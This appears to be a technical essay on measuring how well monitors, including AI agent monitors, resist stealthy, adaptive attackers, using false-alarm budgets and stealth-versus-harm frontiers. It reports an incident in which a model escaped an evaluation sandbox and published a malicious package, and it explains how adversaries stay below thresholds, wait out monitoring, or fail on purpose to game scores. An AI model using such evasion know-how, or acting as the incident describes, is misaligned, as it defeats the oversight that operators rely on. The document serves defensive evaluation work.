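| Backchannel | Use of a machine inside the network | Nothing | It has sent out a file of a given size |

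The payoffs depend heavily on these assumptions. For example, the entry for backchannels is right if half a file is useless to the attacker. But if the file is a list of passwords, the attacker can still use whatever it received before the defender noticed, and the payoff is more like that of reconnaissance.

Collins illustrates the method with an invented attack in which 10,000 bots try to overwhelm a web server that can handle 500 requests a second. A bot sending two requests a second is never detected, and the probability of detection rises towards one as it sends more. Multiplying a bot's request rate by its chance of going undetected gives a payoff of 2.0 at two requests a second, 2.1 at three and 1.6 at ten. The attacker therefore does best with a low rate. At three requests a second, about 167 undetected bots are enough to fill the server's capacity. Collins stresses that the numbers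 are only good for rough comparisons, since both the traffic and the detection curve are made up.

A detector succeeds outright if it keeps the attacker from ever reaching the limit, but Collins expected this to be rare. More often, the tester would compare two detectors by how much an attacker could gain against each in the same time, or by how long the attacker would need to gain a given amount.

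A decade later, researchers still evaluated intrusion detectors mainly by accuracy and performance, according to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of how security tools are evaluated.

### When the detector responds too

In Collins and Reiter's work, the attacker adapts to the detector, but the detector doesn't change. Game theorists let both sides adapt. One of their first results was that a detector may do better by acting partly at random.

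Cárdenas and colleagues give the example of a network whose computers pass on each other's messages. Some computers cheat by dropping messages. A watchdog program detects 75% of the dropped messages but also raises a false alarm for 50% of the messages that were passed on properly. If the operator believes every alarm, the cheating computers can raise the error rate to 50% by behaving well. If the operator ignores every alarm, they can raise it to 100% by dropping everything. But if the operator ignores a random fifth of the alarms, the error rate is 40% however often they cheat. The operator gives up the chance of a lower error rate to guarantee that it won't exceed 40%.

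Dritsoula and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about attacks of different sizes. An attacker can stay just below a fixed threshold, so the defender should vary the threshold at random. They also prove that the defender loses nothing by setting its thresholds on the attacker's reward (how much the observed behaviour would be worth to an attacker) instead of on how unusual the behaviour looks. At equilibrium, all the attacks in use have the same expected payoff. If the attacker loses 100 when caught, an attack worth 60 must therefore have a detection probability ten percentage points higher than an attack worth 50.

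*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) applies the idea to the ROC curve. An ordinary ROC curve is drawn for fixed attacks, while the paper's equilibrium ROC curve shows the detection and false-alarm rates after the attacker has chosen its best response to the detector.

In their model the attacker can alter the messages that reach the detector, but it pays a penalty that grows as the altered messages depart from the originals. A number *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Against a detector that doesn't expect any tampering, the attacker leaves innocent users' messages alone and makes the malicious messages that would raise an alarm less common. The detection rate falls from *d* to

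*d* × *w* / (*d* × *w* + 1 − *d*), where *w* = *e*^(−1/*λ*)

Hu and colleagues test the model on 25,193 connection records derived from the DARPA project. Their detector looks at a single feature, whether a login failed, which was true of about 97% of malicious connections and 29% of normal ones. Putting those figures into the formula gives:

| Penalty weight *λ* | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
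|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 97% | 29% |
| 1 | 91% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 29% |

Hu and colleagues use 0.2 for their curves. At that setting, a detector that looks nearly perfect on the original data misses five attacks in six. A detector with a rule adjusted for tampering does better, but still worse than if there were no tampering. Both kinds of detector improve when they can use many messages from the same user.

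The table also shows that the result depends almost entirely on *λ*. This is a weakness of the approach because Hu and colleagues chose that number instead of measuring it. To use the curve in practice, a tester would have to find out how much tampering reduces an attacker's payoff.

### What carries over to AI monitors

AI monitoring can learn most from the order in which Collins and Reiter worked. They began with the number of false alarms a person could handle, calculated the false-alarm rate from that, and then asked what an attacker could gain. AI researchers often start with a round false-alarm rate such as 1% or 5%. A company whose agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a day, and whose reviewers can read 100 false flags a day, needs a rate no higher than 0.01%. A frontier measured at 1% would describe a monitor that raises about 10,000 false flags a day, far more than the reviewers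 could read.

The difference between harvesting and scanning also applies to AI monitors. If an agent puts a flaw into code and an offline monitor flags it the next morning, engineers can usually remove the flaw, so the agent loses its gains as a harvesting bot does. If the agent sends confidential data outside the company, a flag the next morning doesn't bring the data back. In the second case, stealth is worth less to the adversary and a real-time monitor is worth more. Anyone who reports a payoff score has to state which case it assumes.

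Dritsoula and colleagues' result suggests that monitors should estimate how much damage an agent's actions would do if it meant harm, as well as scoring how suspicious the transcript looks, and flag more damaging actions at a lower level of suspicion. That seems sensible for an agent with access to a company's training data, for example, although their proof relies on the attacker keeping its reward even when caught.

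The assumption that attempts are independent is harder to defend for AI monitors. In the example of the bot that reaches 20 machines per attempt, a 10% detection probability limited the attacker to about 70 machines, because repeated attempts would eventually be detected. Suppose instead that the detector always catches one attack design in ten and never catches the other nine. The average detection rate is still 10%, but an attacker that picks one design at random and uses it nine times reaches an expected 162 machines, and the expected total grows with every further attempt. A language model that overlooks a harmful action once will probably overlook a similar one next time, so multiplying probabilities can make a monitor look much safer than it is.

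Collins and Reiter's way of describing the attack space doesn't carry over to AI agents, because no short list of measurements determines how likely a monitor is to flag free-form text and code. They could describe a harvesting attack with two numbers, *a* and *s*, and 140 combinations covered the range they cared about. They measured detection on random attacks with the chosen values, so an attacker who picked its targets carefully might have done somewhat better than their map implies. For an AI agent, that gap could be enormous. Two transcripts might contain the same number of actions and do the same damage, while one is obviously an attack and the other looks like routine maintenance.

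Payoffs are harder to count too. A tester can easily count the machines an attacker has taken over, but can't easily add up the harm from a subtly biased experiment or a partly useful answer about a weapon. In some settings, such as industrial control systems or limits on how much data can leak, an attack can be described by a few measurable quantities, so a tester can still calculate the frontier directly. For most AI agents, the tester has to look for the strongest attacks one at a time and can never be certain that no better one exists.

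## Choosing the axes and defining the frontier

An evaluator measuring a frontier must decide how many false alarms to allow, how to score an attack's effects and what counts as going undetected. The limit on false alarms comes first, because a monitor can stop every attack by flagging everything. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) addresses the same problem in tests that certify AI systems as safe. A tester who certifies nothing never approves a dangerous system, so Singh compares tests only after fixing how often they must approve a harmless one.

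### The false-alarm budget

The budget can be a rate, such as 0.01% of harmless transcripts, or a time between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) uses a time, *γ*, which is the average number of observations between false alarms when nothing is wrong. A rate of 0.01% corresponds to a *γ* of 10,000 transcripts. For the company with 1,000,000 transcripts a day, that means one false flag about every 14 minutes.

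If the agents start producing twice as many transcripts, a fixed rate doubles the reviewers' work, while a fixed budget of 14 minutes forces the company to halve the rate. Reviewers' time is usually the limiting factor, so it makes sense to set the budget in time and convert it to a rate for testing.

Either form needs a unit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which is about detecting when a language model starts making things up, counts *γ* in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One false alarm per 10,000 tokens amounts to about one per transcript if the transcripts are 10,000 tokens long, so it is less strict than it sounds.

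The evaluator then needs a threshold that meets the budget. In some industrial systems, a formula gives this threshold. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) uses a detector that compares sensor readings with predictions and adds up the squared differences, scaled by the usual noise. Because the noise follows a known bell curve, the threshold for two sensors is −2 × ln *f*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate. This gives 6.0 for a rate of 5% and 9.2 for 1%.

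Nobody has such a formula for a language model reading transcripts, so evaluators calibrate on innocent runs, as METR did. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) sets a separate 5% threshold for each agent model, then measures the false-alarm rate again on fresh innocent runs. The second measurement matters because a threshold tuned on one sample rarely gives exactly the same rate on another, and a monitor whose false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2% gets an unfair advantage in any comparison.

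### A scale for effectiveness

The right scale depends on the harm.

| Scale | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Whether the agent installed an unsafe package | Gives no credit for partial harm |
| Damage | Days of delay to a research project | Testers have to estimate it |
| Data leaked | Number of customer records sent out | Treats all records as equally sensitive |
| Accuracy kept | Share of questions a model still answers correctly once someone has got past its filter | Has only a loose link to real-world harm |

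Whatever the scale, someone has to judge the results. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much trouble this causes when researchers compare attacks on chatbots. If an attack truly succeeds a share *α* of the time, then

measured success = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × *α* + (share of failures the judge mistakes for successes) × (1 − *α*)

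They give an example of two chatbots that each yield to half of all attacks, and a judge that is right 80% of the time about both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly failures counted as successes for the first chatbot and successes counted as failures for the second. A frontier can be distorted in the same way. If the judge overrates one type of attack, the frontier will be too high wherever that type sets it, so testers should check the judge's errors separately for each type.

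Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test set. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case. A scale built on such requests measures how often a model complies rather than how much harm it does.

### A scale for stealth

Stealth can be the chance that a single action goes unflagged, the chance that a whole transcript does, or the chance that the adversary gets through a series of attempts before the first detection. The choice changes the numbers enormously. If the monitor catches each attempt with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then

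chance of no detection in *n* attempts = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* = 5%, an adversary has a 95% chance of evading detection over one attempt, 77% over five, 36% over twenty and 0.6% over a hundred. The monitor would catch about half of such adversaries by the fourteenth attempt. Effectiveness has to be measured over the same number of attempts as stealth. Pairing the damage from twenty attempts with the stealth of one would make the monitor look far worse than it is.

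Detection is rarely independent, though. Uneven detection helps an adversary that repeats itself, as with the bot that used one attack design nine times. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in chatbot tests. Across most settings of the model, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20%, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries varied widely, depending on how evenly the chances of success were spread over the requests.

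A per-action rate can describe a transcript poorly, as an incident recounted by Griffin and colleagues shows. During a cybersecurity evaluation, a misconfiguration let Claude Mythos 5 reach the real internet, where it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Its reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. Anthropic's offline monitor, run on the incident later, flagged only about 1% of the actions. If those flags were independent, the chance of at least one flag in a hundred actions would be 63%. But the same mistaken belief ran through the reasoning, so the monitor's errors were probably far from independent. Testers should therefore run whole sequences of attempts and count how many go undetected.

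Griffin and colleagues aim to estimate the chance that the monitor fails to flag the transcript containing an agent's first dangerous action. This measure suits a developer who would stop using the agent after one detection, but it is less suitable for a filter on a public chatbot, where the same person can try hundreds of times.

Repeated attempts also raise effectiveness. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one attack method a success rate of 89% and another 31%, but allowed the first 392 tries per request and the second only one. Retrying helps less when the adversary can be detected. If each try has a 1% chance of success and a separate 5% chance of a flag that ends the attempts, the adversary succeeds before its first flag only 17% of the time.

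The size of the change an attack makes, such as the number of lines of code it alters, can be a misleading measure of stealth, because a small change can be obvious if the system never normally behaves that way, and a large one can go unnoticed within ordinary variation. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) makes this argument for automated controllers.

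Evaluators also have to decide whether a flag counts as detection. Hashemi and colleagues distinguish attacks that raise no alarms from attacks that raise them exactly as often as normal operation does. An operator who only watches the number of alarms would not notice the second kind, and the harm these attacks can do has no upper limit because the model doesn't restrict what happens during the expected alarms. For AI monitors, counting every flag as a detection is reasonable if a competent reviewer reads each one. If reviewers only sample the flags, stealth should include the chance that nobody reads the one the attack raised.

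### The frontier and the cost of getting caught

With the axes in place, let *q* be the share of all attempts with a given attack that go unflagged, and *h* the average effectiveness of those unflagged attempts. The attacker's frontier is

*F*(*s*) = the greatest *h* among attacks with *q* of at least *s*

or zero if no attack is stealthy enough. *F* never rises as *s* rises, because a stricter requirement only removes attacks from the list. Finding a new attack can raise *F* but never lower it. For the two invented monitors, A and B, the earlier table of required stealth levels already gives *F*.

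*F* assumes that the adversary has a required level of stealth. An adversary that simply dislikes getting caught will weigh the risk against the gain. If *c* is the cost of getting caught, in the same units as effectiveness, the adversary's best expected payoff is

*V*(*c*) = the greatest value of *q* × *h* − (1 − *q*) × *c* over all attacks, or zero if every value is negative

This is almost the payoff that Khodabakhsh and Akhtar use for people who fool face-recognition systems, except that the reward varies between attacks and attacks themselves cost nothing. The zero is there because the adversary can always choose not to attack. For A and B the payoffs are:

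| Attack | Against A, *c* = 20 | Against A, *c* = 40 | Against B, *c* = 20 | Against B, *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-strength | −17.6 | −37.2 | −10.4 | −28.8 |
| Medium | **20** | 10 | −12 | −30 |
| Small | 18 | **17** | **4** | −4 |
| *V*(*c*) | 20 | 17 | 4 | 0 |

When the penalty for being caught, *c*, is 40, the adversary still expects to gain 17 against A but does best not to attack against B. A monitor deters an attack when the probability of catching it is above *h* / (*h* + *c*). At *c* = 40, the thresholds are 71% for full-strength attacks, 60% for medium ones and 33% for small ones. B exceeds all three, catching 92%, 90% and 40%. A catches 98% of full-strength attacks, far more than necessary, but only 50% of medium ones and 5% of small ones. B deters this adversary completely once *c* exceeds 30, whereas A does so only once *c* exceeds 380.

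Those two figures are also the total harm an adversary can expect if it repeats the small attack until it is first flagged and detection undoes only the last attempt. That total is *q* × *h* / (1 − *q*). Against A, the adversary succeeds 19 times on average before a flag, and each success is worth 20. This assumes that the attempts are independent, so the real gap between the monitors could be larger or smaller.

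*V* measures how well the adversary does, which differs from how much the defender loses. As *c* rises from 20 to 40, the expected undetected harm against A falls from 30 to 19, because the adversary switches from the medium attack to the small one when *c* passes about 24. Against B, it falls from 12 to 0. A company that wants to know its own losses should report the expected undetected harm alongside *V*.

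The formula also applies only if a flag cancels the harm. If it doesn't, for example because an agent has already sent data outside the company, the payoff becomes *h* − (1 − *q*) × *c*. At *c* = 20, the adversary uses the full-strength attack against either monitor and gets 80.4 against A and 81.6 against B. A is now slightly better, but neither monitor lowers the payoff much.

The cost *c* is the hardest number to find. For a model, it might depend on what the model could achieve later if it isn't caught now, which a tester can't observe, so it is more practical to publish *V* for a range of costs. *F* is also worth publishing, because *V* can leave out attacks that the adversary in the formula would never pick. Against B, that adversary prefers the small attack at every cost, so *V* doesn't reflect the 8% of full-strength attacks that get through, even though a reckless adversary might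 try a full-strength attack.

### Adversaries that mix attacks

So far the adversary has picked one attack and stuck to it. It could also choose at random each time, which matters if it only needs a certain *average* stealth. Suppose it needs an average of 0.7 against A. Only the small attack meets that by itself, and its effectiveness is 20. But if the adversary uses the medium attack 56% of the time and the small one 44%, its average stealth is 0.7 and its average effectiveness is 42. Expected undetected harm also rises, from 19 to 25.

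On a graph, mixing replaces the steps of *F* with straight lines between the best attacks. Whether to draw those lines depends on the adversary. They are appropriate for a group with a thousand accounts that can tolerate losing 300 of them, because its limit applies to the average across accounts. A model that faces shutdown after one detection can't average its risk over many attempts, so the steps should be kept.

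Mixing attacks at random doesn't change *V*, because the payoff of a mix is an average of the payoffs of the attacks in it, and an average can't exceed the largest. Adversaries have a reason to mix if the defender watches and adjusts, as in the equilibrium Dritsoula and colleagues describe, but that reason doesn't apply when testing a fixed monitor.

Testers should exclude runs in which the adversary does nothing. An agent that attacks at full strength in one run out of ten goes unflagged in about 90% of runs, even though monitor B catches 92% of its attacks.

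### Limits on any monitor

How far down could a perfect monitor push the frontier? That depends on how different the attack looks from normal behaviour. The best possible test asks how much more probable the observed actions would be if an attack were under way than if it were not, and flags the transcript when that ratio is high enough. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio during an attack:

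*D* = the sum, over everything the monitor might observe, of *P*₁ × ln(*P*₁ / *P*₀)

where *P*₁ is the probability of an observation during an attack and *P*₀ its probability in normal work. *D* measures the evidence in one observation, in units called nats, and it is zero if attacks and normal work look identical.

For example, suppose an agent opens a sensitive file in 10% of its actions normally and in 20% during an attack, and the monitor has nothing else to go on. Then *D* is about 0.044 nats per action, or 0.89 nats for a transcript of twenty independent actions. A monitor's detection probability *p* and false-alarm rate *f* must satisfy

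*p* × ln(*p* / *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*)) ≤ total *D*

At a 1% false-alarm rate, this caps detection at 33%, though even the best possible test in this case catches only about 18%. The monitor can't do better than that without more evidence, such as the agent's reasoning.

Small differences take many observations to detect. Singh calculates that telling an event rate of 45% from one of 46%, with modest error rates, takes about 22,900 trials on average. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) uses this to define stealth in a way that doesn't depend on any particular detector. An attack is *ε*-stealthy if no detector with a limited miss rate can make its false-alarm probability shrink faster than *e*^(−*εk*) as the number of observations *k* grows.

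For a monitor that watches a continuous stream, the same quantity limits speed. A standard method, CuSum, keeps a running total of the log ratios, resets it whenever it falls below zero and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. As *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, each observation pushes the total down on average in normal times and up by *D* during an attack. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average delay is roughly

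delay ≈ ln *γ* / *D*

If the monitor is allowed one false alarm per million actions and each action of the attack supplies 0.1 nats of evidence, the delay is about 138 actions. Allowing only a tenth as many false alarms adds 23 actions. The delay is very short when the evidence is strong. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that its signals supply about 3.5 nats per token, so at one false alarm per hundred tokens the minimum delay is 1.3 tokens.

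By this formula, a strict budget adds little delay, but the formula assumes that the attack stays the same when the budget changes. Ramtin and colleagues drop that assumption and study an adversary that knows *γ* and makes its attack subtler as *γ* grows. If the adversary keeps *D* at about 1/*γ*, their result gives an average delay of roughly 0.46 × *γ*. With one false alarm per million actions, the attack runs for an average of about 460,000 actions before detection.

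Such a subtle attack does little harm per action, so they also calculate the total harm. If harm per action grows with the square root of *D*, as it does when an attack slightly shifts some average and does harm in proportion to the shift, the greatest total harm grows with the square root of *γ*. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold then lets the adversary do about ten times as much harm. This is another reason to measure the frontier at the budget the company will use.

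Bai and colleagues prove that an attack with a divergence of zero is harmless in their setting, where an attacker who leaves the sensor readings statistically unchanged can't make the controller's estimates any worse. But they measure harm through the same readings that the detector uses. An AI agent can do harm that leaves no trace in what the monitor reads, or wait until monitoring stops. In Singh's simulations of robots working together, an adversary that stayed dormant until the tester issued a certificate went on to cause a safety violation in 34 of 36 episodes. In another test, continuing to monitor after certification cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, though partly by preventing some of the tasks from running.

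Nobody can calculate *D* for free-form text and code, because the two sets of probabilities are unknown. For AI agents, the theory is mainly a warning that every frontier has a floor, and that a disappointing result may mean the monitor needs access to more information.

### Counting only the attacks that succeed

Many evaluations reasonably leave failed attacks out of the miss rate because a failed attack does no harm. Griffin and colleagues point out in an appendix that a red team, the testers who play the adversary, can then raise the miss rate by turning flagged successes into failures. A team that wants a high score should therefore fail on purpose when the monitor is likely to catch it.

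In this example, 80 of 100 attempts succeed. The monitor flags 72 of the successes and 10 of the 20 failures. The table compares this with two ways the adversary could sacrifice 40 of the flagged successes. It could fail those attempts but still get flagged, or give up before doing anything suspicious.

| Score | As tested | 40 fail but still get flagged | 40 give up unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
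| Unflagged successes ÷ all successes | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Unflagged successes ÷ (all successes + flagged failures) | 8.9% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Unflagged successes ÷ all attempts | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Griffin and colleagues propose the middle score as a stricter alternative. The scores differed little in their main tests because around 80% of attempts succeeded. The miss rate fell from 6.4% to 5.4% for their best prompts, and from 20.8% to 17.5% for a model trained to attack. The joint rate in the last row, which is their miss rate multiplied by the share of attempts that succeeded, comes to about 5.1% and 17.3%. But leaving out failures can remove whole tasks from the result. None of the prompted agents managed to create a backdoor administrator role, so the miss rate for those prompts doesn't measure whether the monitor would notice one.

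Giving up early is harder to judge. A real adversary gains nothing by failing after a flag, but it may gain a lot by skipping risky tasks, and a test that never credits this would underestimate a patient adversary. *V* handles both cases. If a success is worth 1 and the penalty for getting caught is *c* = 0.1, the original attack has a negative expected payoff, and so does the version that fails and still gets flagged. The version that gives up early has an expected payoff of about 0.04 per opportunity. With *c* = 0, *V* is the highest joint rate any attack achieves.

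METR calls the joint rate "percent uncaught". It depends on both the agent's skill and its stealth, so a more competent agent can raise it even if the monitor stays the same. Anyone who publishes it should therefore also give the success rate.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, uses another single score, the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor does not flag. *Controllable Chains of Thought* uses the same score, but in its side-task tests the detection rate covers only successful attempts. The score is low for a monitor that flags everything or nothing, so it is a useful check on careless thresholds. But it is about the same for a monitor that catches 90% of attacks with 10% false alarms as for one that catches 82% with 1%, and at a company with a million transcripts a day, the first would raise about 90,000 more false flags daily. The score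 also depends on the mix of attacks the tester chose. On full-strength attacks it is 0.97 for A and 0.91 for B, the same misleading order as the detection rate alone gives.

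## Calculating the frontier when the attack can be modelled

To calculate a frontier, a tester has to predict a system's normal behaviour well enough to know how far an attacker can depart from it without triggering an alarm. This is possible for an industrial plant, because its tanks and pumps obey the laws of physics, and for a server that runs a language model, because a second copy of the model can repeat the server's work to check the result. The harm is also easy to measure in both cases, in metres of water or bits of stolen data.

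### When the attacker never trips the alarm

In a typical plant, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends commands to pumps and valves. A detector uses a model of the plant to predict each reading from earlier readings and commands. For example, if an intake valve has been open for a minute, the water level should have risen by a known amount. A large gap between the prediction and the reading suggests a fault or an attack.

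Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), tried this on a room-sized water-treatment plant. One stage keeps the water's pH near 7 by switching an acid pump on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. Their better detector caught an attack on the pH sensor, another on the pump and several random attacks, so its ROC curve for these attacks would have shown 100% detection.

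They thought this score meant very little, because "it is very easy to create attacks that can be detected." They therefore assumed a much stronger attacker, who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays just below it. If the operator lowers the threshold, this attacker makes smaller changes. The detection rate is then zero at every threshold, so the ROC curve is a flat line at zero for good and bad detectors alike. Any other score based on the detection rate, such as expected cost, fails for the same reason.

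Detectors still differ in how much damage they let this attacker do. The attacker has to keep the readings close to what the physics predicts to avoid an alarm, and a better detector allows smaller deviations. Urbina and colleagues therefore measured the greatest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, instead of the detection rate. They plotted this against the expected time between false alarms, and the detector with the lower curve is better.

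Their curve shows the attacker's frontier with stealth fixed at 1 and the false-alarm budget varying, while *F* fixes the budget and varies stealth. An attacker who controls a sensor can achieve a stealth of 1 because it knows exactly what number it is sending and how the detector will treat it. Nobody can predict a language model's verdict on a transcript with that precision, so lower levels of stealth also matter for AI monitors.

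### How to calculate each axis

For the damage axis, the tester chooses a measure of harm, such as the drop in pH, and a list of thresholds for the detector's score. For each threshold, the tester calculates the false reading at each time step of the attack that does the most harm without pushing the score over the threshold. The largest harm at any step is the height of the curve at that threshold.

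This attacker is greedy, so it takes the most harmful option at each step without planning ahead. In a plant with complicated dynamics, an attacker who planned ahead might do more damage, so the calculated curve could be too low. Urbina and colleagues encourage designers to choose their own measure of harm, such as loss of product quality or the deviation at the end of the attack.

For the false-alarm axis, the tester runs the detector on a recording of normal operation and divides the recording's length by the number of alarms. Four alarms in eight hours would give an average of two hours between false alarms.

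Reviewers' limited time is one reason to set the budget as a time instead of a rate. Another, from Urbina and colleagues, is that some detectors don't make a fixed number of decisions. After each reading, a detector that accumulates evidence can declare the plant normal, raise an alarm or wait for another reading. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions the detector makes.

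### Single readings and running totals

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever the gap between prediction and reading exceeds a threshold *τ*. The alternative is a version of CuSum, the running-total method, that adds up the gaps themselves. After each reading,

new total = old total + size of the gap − *δ*, or zero if that is negative

and the detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds its threshold. The allowance *δ* is a little larger than the average gap in normal operation, so that ordinary noise doesn't build up.

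Deviations carry over from one step to the next when the detector predicts each reading from the last reported one, so an attacker who has shifted the reading by 0.5 can shift it by another 0.5 at the next step. Over 100 steps, a single-reading test with a threshold of 0.5 then allows a total deviation of 50. A cumulative test with a threshold of 5 and an allowance of 0.1 lets the attacker shift the reading by 5.1 at the first step, which brings the running total to 5. After that, the attacker can add only 0.1 per step, so the total deviation after 100 steps is 5.1 + 99 × 0.1 = 15.

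In general, the single-reading test allows *n* × *τ* after *n* steps, and the cumulative test allows its threshold plus *n* × *δ*:

| Length of attack | Single-reading test | Cumulative test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 steps | 5 | 6 |
| 100 steps | 50 | 15 |
| 1,000 steps | 500 | 105 |

The cumulative test is much better against long attacks, but the single-reading test is better against attacks of up to 12 steps. If deviations didn't carry over, the single-reading test would be better at any length, because the largest deviation would be 0.5 instead of 5.1. The comparison also assumes that both settings give the same time between false alarms, which a tester would have to check.

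Most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed tested each reading alone. In their comparisons, the cumulative test constrained the attacker more than testing each reading alone did, whether on the test plant, on data from a working water facility or in simulations. The one exception was a simulation with thresholds so low that a false alarm came every two or three seconds, which no operator would accept.

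Designers of AI monitors face a similar choice. If a monitor flags a transcript only when a single step looks bad enough, an agent can take any number of slightly suspicious steps, whereas a monitor that keeps a running total of suspicion across steps would eventually catch them.

### Flooding a tank and acidifying water

In the test plant, the controller closes a tank's inlet when the reported water level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. An attacker who makes the reported level lag behind the real one succeeds if the difference reaches 0.3 metres. In the plant's model of this tank, the level changes by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the tank's base. This model is simple and very accurate, so Urbina and colleagues could keep it fixed and compare the two tests. They used 20 different undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average, and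 eight hours of normal operation to count false alarms.

With the single-reading test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was very low, and a threshold that low caused many false alarms. With the cumulative test, a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes was enough to prevent a spill. The 170-minute figure is rough because it corresponds to only about three false alarms in eight hours. The true average could be anything from about one hour to half a day.

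The pH experiment used the same cumulative test with three models of the plant. The pH is harder to predict than a water level because it responds to the acid after a delay and not in proportion to the dose. A pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes, pipes and sensors. Across ten undetected attacks lasting four minutes on average, the most detailed nonlinear model limited the attacker best. An attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 against that model, but less than three against a simpler nonlinear model or a linear one.

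None of the three models could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely, so a better model only gives the operators more time to notice the problem in some other way. The published curves also stop at about two minutes between false alarms. They are good evidence about which model is best, but they don't show how much protection a plant would get at a false-alarm rate its staff could tolerate.

### Which data to use for which axis

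No single source of data is good for both axes, as Urbina and colleagues' comparison shows:

| Source of data | For counting false alarms | For measuring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Working plant | Best | Worst |
| Test plant | Partly suitable | Partly suitable |
| Simulation | Worst | Best |

A working plant has all the noise and odd events that cause false alarms, but nobody can attack it as an experiment. A test plant allows some attacks, but it is smaller and its owners don't want it damaged. Urbina and colleagues left out one group of attacks on the test plant because switching the pumps on and off quickly would have damaged them. A simulation allows any attack, but it produces realistic false alarms only if its noise is realistic.

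They used all three. For real data, they recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large American water facility with over 100 controllers, and calculated what an undetected attacker could have done to the recorded signals. Many signals were correlated. A model that used one signal to help predict another limited an undetected attacker more than a model of each signal alone, provided the attacker controlled only one of them.

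For attacks on equipment instead of sensors, they simulated a power grid that should run at 60 hertz. With a basic controller, which reacts only to the current error, the attacker could hold the frequency well away from 60. A controller that also reacts to the accumulated error brought the frequency back to 60, so the attacker could cause only a temporary deviation. That deviation could still be large, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 hertz can permanently damage generators. Changing the controller therefore moved the frontier without any change to the detector, but whether this was an improvement depends on whether the tester scores the lasting deviation or the peak.

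An evaluator of AI monitors can divide the work in the same way, by counting false alarms on real transcripts and measuring damage in staged attacks. This works only if the monitor responds to staged attacks as it would to the same attacks in real traffic. A monitor that reacts to something artificial about the staging will look better than it is.

Calculation also fails if the attacker controls all of the detector's inputs. An attacker who controls every sensor and pump can report exactly what the model predicts while doing anything to the plant. The divergence between attack and normal operation is then zero, and the possible harm has no limit, so the detector needs at least one source of information that the attacker can't fake.

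For systems that respond to alarms automatically, Urbina and colleagues suggest changing the false-alarm axis to measure the harm the response does when there is no attack, since this matters more than the number of false alarms. The same is true of a chatbot filter, where wrongly blocking a question about medication may matter more than wrongly blocking a joke.

### When stealth isn't worth the trouble

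So far, the attacker has only considered attacks that stay hidden. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which the attacker would do better without staying hidden. It simulates a four-way intersection where an attacker has changed the timing of the traffic lights. Safety hardware prevents crossing streams of traffic from having a green light at the same time, so the worst the attacker can do is cause a jam.

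They trained their detector on one simulated month of normal traffic and set its threshold so that it raised no false alarms in a second month. They then simulated attacks of many sizes. Larger attacks were less stealthy, but they blocked so much more traffic that the total number of vehicles held up before detection rose steadily with attack size, which made stealth "essentially pointless in this example."

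An attack's total damage is the number of vehicles it blocks per hour multiplied by the hours until detection. About 2,700 vehicles an hour reach the simulated intersection. Suppose a subtle attack blocks 2% of them and is detected after three hours, while a crude one blocks 40% and is detected after half an hour. The subtle attack blocks about 160 vehicles in total and the crude one 540. Stealth increases total damage only if halving the damage per hour more than doubles the time to detection.

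This result comes from one simulated intersection, where the attacker, like the scanning bots in Collins and Reiter's work, keeps the damage it does before it is caught and faces no penalty afterwards. A saboteur who wanted to come back every week, or who feared arrest, might still choose the subtle attack. In the simulated case, the obvious attack remains the main threat, and the operator can limit it only by responding faster.

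Laszka and colleagues also simulated four-by-four grids of roads in which the attacker could take over two intersections. They compared a single false-alarm rate for the whole network with separate rates for each intersection. Separate rates led to slightly more false alarms but far less damage from attacks, so total losses were much lower.

### Random thresholds

Cárdenas and Dritsoula showed that a detector can benefit from randomness. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) consider a defender that chooses at random among several thresholds and redraws its choice from time to time. They calculate how often it should use each threshold if it wants to limit both false alarms and damage.

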